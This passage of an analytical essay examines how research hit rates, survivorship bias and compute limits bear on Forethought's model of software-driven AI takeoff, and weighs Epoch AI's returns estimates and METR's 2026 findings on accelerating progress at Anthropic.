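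If none of 200 randomly chosen ideas worked, the true hit rate would probably be below 1.5%, but that would still allow up to 150 successes among 10,000 ideas. A random sample also covers only ideas that somebody has thought of and written down.

Repeated searches with fixed compute come closest to measuring what a forecast needs. Suppose a lab gives an agent the same number of chips and amount of time each year, and asks it to improve the latest training recipe for a model of fixed size. If the gains in three successive years are 1.30×, 1.14× and 1.07×, their logarithms are halving each year. If that continued, all later searches together would add about 1.07×. Gains of 1.30×, 1.28× and 1.31× would suggest that plenty of improvement was left.

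The agents will also improve from year to year, which could hide a shrinking pool of improvements. To separate the two effects, the lab could keep an old agent and run both it and a new agent on the new recipe. If the old agent finds far less than it did the year before, the improvements within its reach are running out. If the new agent still does well, its better judgement lets it find ideas that the old one couldn't. The lab would also have to repeat the test at several model sizes, because some improvements can help large training runs but do nothing in small ones.

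## What hit rates change in forecasts of software-driven takeoff

Without repeated searches of that kind, forecasters must estimate the remaining supply from past totals. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden did this in a 2025 model for Forethought. The model simulates a software-driven takeoff on a fixed stock of chips. It has no separate variable for the hit rate, but the hit rate affects several of its inputs. A low hit rate affects the forecast much less than one that falls as software improves.

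### The growth equation

The simulation starts when AI can do all the research at an AI company. Forethought assumes that 30 AI systems take over from each human researcher, each as capable as the human but thinking 30 times as fast. Software then improves at this rate:

growth rate of S = a × L^(λα) × C^(λ(1 − α)) × S^(−β)

Here S is the level of software, L is research labour, C is compute for experiments, and a is a constant that sets the overall speed. S doubles when software improvements help as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

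The exponent α is the importance of labour relative to experiments, and Forethought's middle estimate of 0.5 makes them equally important. The parameter λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. When λ is 0.6, doubling both labour and compute makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The parameter β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. When β is 0.25, each doubling of software cuts the growth rate by about 16% if labour and compute stay the same.

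But labour doesn't stay the same, because the AI systems do the research and L rises in proportion to S. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα) through the extra labour and divides it by 2^β because ideas are harder to find. So

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λα).

Doublings speed up if r, the ratio λα/β, is above 1. With the middle estimates, λα is 0.30 and β is 0.25, so r is 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 3.4% less time than the one before.

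Forethought runs the simulation many times with different values for three main inputs:

| Input | Range | Middle value | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× to 32× | 8× | Surveys of researchers and simple calculations |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Past progress in computer vision, with adjustments |
| Distance to the ceiling on software | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 | Comparison with human learning, plus guesses |

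It also varies λα, which affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down. As software approaches the ceiling, r falls steadily to zero. If r starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude, and progress slows from then on.

In about 60% of the simulations, software alone delivers at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and in about 20% it delivers at least ten years' worth. It delivers the same amounts within four months in about 40% and 10% of the simulations. A "year's worth" means a year of recent progress from compute and software combined. Forethought assumes that software contributed half of that, so three years' worth of AI progress takes six years' worth of software progress. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific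 numbers.

### Low hit rates and falling hit rates

Software's growth rate depends on how many ideas researchers test, what share of them work, and how much the successful ones help. Suppose two labs are identical except that 30% of ideas work at one and 3% at the other. The second lab improves a tenth as fast at every level of software, so each of its doublings takes ten times as long. But the ratio between one doubling time and the next is the same at both labs, so the second lab has a smaller a in the equation and the same r.

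The low hit rate doesn't slow the forecast, because forecasters choose the parameter *a* so that the model starts from the observed pace of progress, which past researchers achieved despite their failures. Learning that 97% of ideas fail is therefore no reason, by itself, to expect slower progress than the model predicts.

Suppose instead that the hit rate drops by 10% each time software doubles, on top of any decline that β already includes. Since 0.9 is about 2^(−0.15), the growth rate is multiplied by S^(−0.15). This raises β from 0.25 to 0.40 and lowers r from 1.2 to 0.75, so each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

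With the other inputs at their middle values, a rough calculation gives about 35 doublings of software in the first year if r starts at 1.2, or 4.4 years' worth of AI progress. If r starts at 0.75, the result is about 15 doublings, or 1.8 years' worth. Even the lower figure is far above the recent pace, which Forethought puts at four doublings a year.

Forethought treats values of r between 0.4 and 3.6 as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 58% chance that r starts above 1. If λα stays at 0.30 and β is 0.15 higher across that range, the chance falls to about 27%.

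β depends on the hit rate multiplied by the average gain per success. If the hit rate falls by 10% but the average gain rises by 11%, β stays the same. That could happen if gains have a long tail and better searches find more of the largest ones. The average gain can also fall, as in Safdar and Saadeldin's project, where it shrank faster than the hit rate.

An extra fall in the hit rate of only 3.4% per doubling would lower r from 1.2 to 1, but it would be very hard to detect. A hit rate of 3% would drop to 2.9%, and a lab would need more than 200,000 experiments before the doubling and as many after it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Over ten doublings, the rate would fall from 3% to 2.1%, and about 2,600 experiments at each end would be enough. Complete logs could therefore help to estimate r, but only if labs kept them for years and kept testing comparable ideas.

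### Failures already included in r

Adjusting r for failures can easily count the same failures twice. Forethought reached its middle value of 1.2 in several steps:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Start with past progress in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Allow for AI becoming more capable, not just cheaper to run | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Allow for compute for experiments no longer growing | 3 |
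| Allow for training runs staying the same size | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse before full automation | 1.2 |

The starting value of r means that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of vision researchers. The researcher count includes people whose published methods nobody adopted. If researchers' ideas failed more often over time, their number had to grow faster to sustain the same progress, which already lowers r. A forecaster who then reduces r because most ideas fail counts those failures twice.

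The last two steps also allow for returns to get worse than they were in the data. To estimate the effect of keeping runs the same size, Forethought uses a measurement of efficiency at a fixed level of performance, which doubled every 16 months instead of every nine. Adding 0.15 to β would require evidence that the hit rate will fall faster than these steps already imply.

The steps are uncertain. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7 for the step that doubles r, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Forethought gave more weight to the experiments but still chose 2. If it had chosen 1.7 and kept the other steps in proportion, r would end at about 1.02. The forecast of acceleration depends heavily on judgements like this one, which have little to do with hit rates.

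Survivorship bias can still affect the starting value of r. The vision estimate counts only researchers who published, so it leaves out anyone whose experiments all failed and who published nothing. The omission doesn't bias r if these people are a constant share of all researchers, because r depends on how fast the total grows. But suppose the number of published researchers grew tenfold while their share of all researchers fell from a half to a quarter. Total effort would have grown twentyfold, and an r estimated at 1.4 should be about 1.1.

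The choice of fields is another source of bias. Researchers tend to measure efficiency in fields that have made enough progress to be interesting. Hardly anyone collects 20 years of data on a method that stalled, so the fields with an estimated r probably did better than average.

### Estimates from chess, vision and other software

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r for five kinds of software. Its most reliable data come from Stockfish, a free chess program with unusually good public records. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves playing strength, and Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent amounts of computing time. It measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes.

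This gave an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Unlike a count of published authors, the number of tests includes the changes that failed. So r is slightly below 1 in the one case with a nearly complete denominator, although 1 is only a little over one standard error away. A test of a chess program is also a different unit of effort from a researcher's time, so it is risky to replace the 1.4 in Forethought's chain with 0.83.

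The middle estimates of r are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. But Epoch AI had only one average growth rate for software in each field, and none of the four results is statistically significant. The data also don't exactly match the model, which requires a measure of how much research a given set of chips can do. The vision data track the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning data track how much practice a system needs. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess and concludes that the evidence is consistent with a software-only takeoff but doesn't strongly support one.

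The study has no estimate for language models, the case that matters most, but a crude one is possible. If vision efficiency doubled every nine months with an r of 1.4, the number of vision researchers must have doubled about every 12.6 months. If language-model research grew at the same rate, the halving time of 8.4 months estimated by Ho and colleagues would give an r of 1.5, and their confidence interval would give a range of 0.9 to 2.8. Even that range may be too narrow, because Epoch AI has warned that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten.

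Estimates outside software are much lower. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy imply an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated their analysis. AI research may well have better returns than the average industry, but its r could be much higher than these estimates and still be below 1.

### A ceiling made of untested ideas

The distance to the ceiling has two parts, and survivorship bias is a problem mainly for the second. Forethought estimates the first by comparing AI with people. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI that can automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, it is 10,000 times less efficient than the brain. Forethought gives a range of two to six orders of magnitude for this gap. The numbers are rough, but the brain shows that such efficiency is possible, and this evidence doesn't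 depend on the record of AI research.

For the second part, Forethought lists ways to learn more efficiently than a human does. People spend little of their lives studying what they will need for their jobs, so more relevant data might give a gain of 3× to 10×. Better explanations might give 3× to 300×, and sharing thoughts directly between copies 3× to 10×. The largest gain, 10× to 100,000×, comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain, which gets very little data for its size. The seven gains on the list multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the top figure to 10 because some gains may overlap.

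These ideas are all untested, and multiplying their gains together assumes that every one works. A history of failed proposals would show how often improvements that sound this plausible turn out to be real. The list might also leave out large improvements that nobody has thought of. Forethought notes that the total would be far bigger than any gain in the historical data, where the largest example is about 100× over three years.

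If none of the seven gains worked and the ceiling were only four orders of magnitude away, r would fall from 1.2 to below 1 once software had become about five times as efficient. With the ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, software would have to become nearly 70 times as efficient before that happened. A lower ceiling would also reduce the starting value of r, because the last step in Forethought's chain assumes a ceiling about ten orders of magnitude away.

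### When there are more ideas than chips

Automated researchers could propose far more ideas than a fixed set of chips can test. Suppose a lab's human researchers have time to try 500 ideas a year, and its chips could test 1,000. If one idea in 50 works, the lab finds 10 improvements a year. An unlimited number of automated researchers would raise this to at most 20, unless they chose better ideas or found ways to test them with less compute.

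With a high hit rate, the lab could avoid much of the testing. If nine ideas in ten helped, it could put ten untested ideas into one training run and expect most of them to work. If only one in fifty helps and many of the others do harm, the same bundle would probably make the model worse, so the lab would find it harder to replace experiments with reasoning.

A low hit rate also means there is more to gain from research taste. Doubling the share of tested ideas that work is as useful as doubling the number of chips for testing them. If one idea in fifty works, perfect choices would make each test fifty times as productive, compared with only twice as productive if one in two works. The best models' results on TasteVal suggest that some of this gain is achievable, although the agents in InnovationEval struggled when they had to invent a method.

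Taste that improves along with software would also counteract a rising β. In the earlier example, the hit rate fell by an extra 10% per doubling. If better choices raised it by 5% per doubling, β would rise by only about 0.08, and r would be 0.90 instead of 0.75. To restore r to 1.2, better choices would have to raise the hit rate by 11% per doubling. But Forethought has already doubled r to allow for more capable AI, and better taste is part of that capability, so adding the whole benefit again would double-count it and overstate r.

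Researchers disagree about how far labour can make up for a shortage of compute. In Forethought's equation, labour can keep substituting for compute at a constant rate, however scarce compute becomes. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. If each of them also thinks 30 times as fast, progress speeds up by another factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total of about 15×. In the lab that can run only 1,000 tests, the same increase in labour would at most double the pace.

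Epoch AI doubts that labour alone could sustain progress, because experiments may drive much of it and better software may not make them much cheaper. Hardware and software have also improved at similar speeds, perhaps because new hardware let researchers explore ideas that had been impractical. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are even more sceptical. According to Forethought, they doubt that a software-only loop would last for more than one order of magnitude of progress.

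AI researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. That implies an exponent on compute of about 0.22, a little less than the 0.30 in Forethought's equation. Plentiful labour could also get more out of a fixed supply of chips by catching bugs before a run starts, stopping bad runs early and designing smaller tests. These points are reasonable, but the researchers were imagining a tenfold cut. Full automation would leave 900 times less compute per unit of labour, and nobody has worked under those conditions.

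Forethought also argues that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so companies have not been able to do many more of them each year, yet software has kept improving. This suggests that progress doesn't require more and more large experiments. But a huge automated workforce would still have to share the small number of these experiments that the compute supply allows.

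### A faster year at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic provides some real-world data on these arguments. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main measurement was Anthropic's own version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

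*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models reduces it to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also be read as showing one sudden improvement with Claude Mythos and otherwise the old pace. A single large discovery could produce that pattern without any general increase in the supply of improvements. Anthropic's unreleased models make this reading much harder to defend. METR also observed no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. This finding bears most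 directly on supply, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

In Forethought's model, evidence about hit rates bears mainly on the initial speed-up. Estimating r would require knowing whether the pace keeps rising as software improves, and by how much for each doubling. Early acceleration can reduce the later jump if partly automated research finds the easier improvements first, leaving fewer for fully automated research.

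Forethought simulated a gradual start of this kind and still found about a 59% chance of three years' worth of progress in one year. The chance of ten years' worth rose to 32%. But this version begins with less advanced software, so Forethought also gave it a higher r and a more distant ceiling, which probably explain the increase.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Growth in training compute also contributes to progress, so software must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner, which raises her estimate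 to about 10×. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12×.

A separate calculation supports a smaller minimum. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), also from METR, infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

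Even if Cotra's 10× is right, the effect on the hit rate is unclear. Suppose software progress tripled. If Anthropic's researchers tested ten times as many ideas, the average test contributed 70% less than before, either because fewer ideas worked or because the successes were smaller. If a chip shortage limited them to three times as many tests, the average contribution stayed the same. Only the first case would suggest that the supply of improvements is shrinking or that researchers are choosing ideas less carefully. We can't use Cotra's estimate to tell which case applies, because she reached 10× by assuming that ideas get harder to find.

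The acceleration is evidence that improvements at Anthropic's scale had not nearly run out by late 2025. If they had, more labour would not have produced something like two years of normal progress in one. But the benchmarks reflect every kind of progress, including expensive discoveries and better training data, so they don't show how many cheap improvements contributed.

Tadepalli argues that compute for research deserves much of the credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips to test the extra ideas. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute is different from research compute. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe how companies use compute on small experiments, synthetic training data and models they never release before the final training run.

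Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up. Applying that share to the 80% that METR credited to AI leaves 44% for AI itself. If the supply of chips were fixed, quadrupling labour would make software improve about 2.1 times as fast, compared with four times as fast if research compute also quadrupled.

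The argument's weakness is that Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. If extra chips were scarce or expensive, the company would have added fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit. If he is right, Anthropic's researchers had plenty of improvements left to find but needed more chips to find them at that speed, so the past year is weaker evidence of an algorithmic overhang.

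Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. Both companies can use the same published research, so a general shortage of ideas would not easily explain why one sped up and the other did not. They may differ in how much research they have automated, how many chips they use for experiments, or how they measure progress. DeepMind's report would be evidence that few algorithmic improvements remain if the company had run many more well-chosen experiments without speeding up. If it ran about as many as before, we would expect steady progress even with many improvements left to find.
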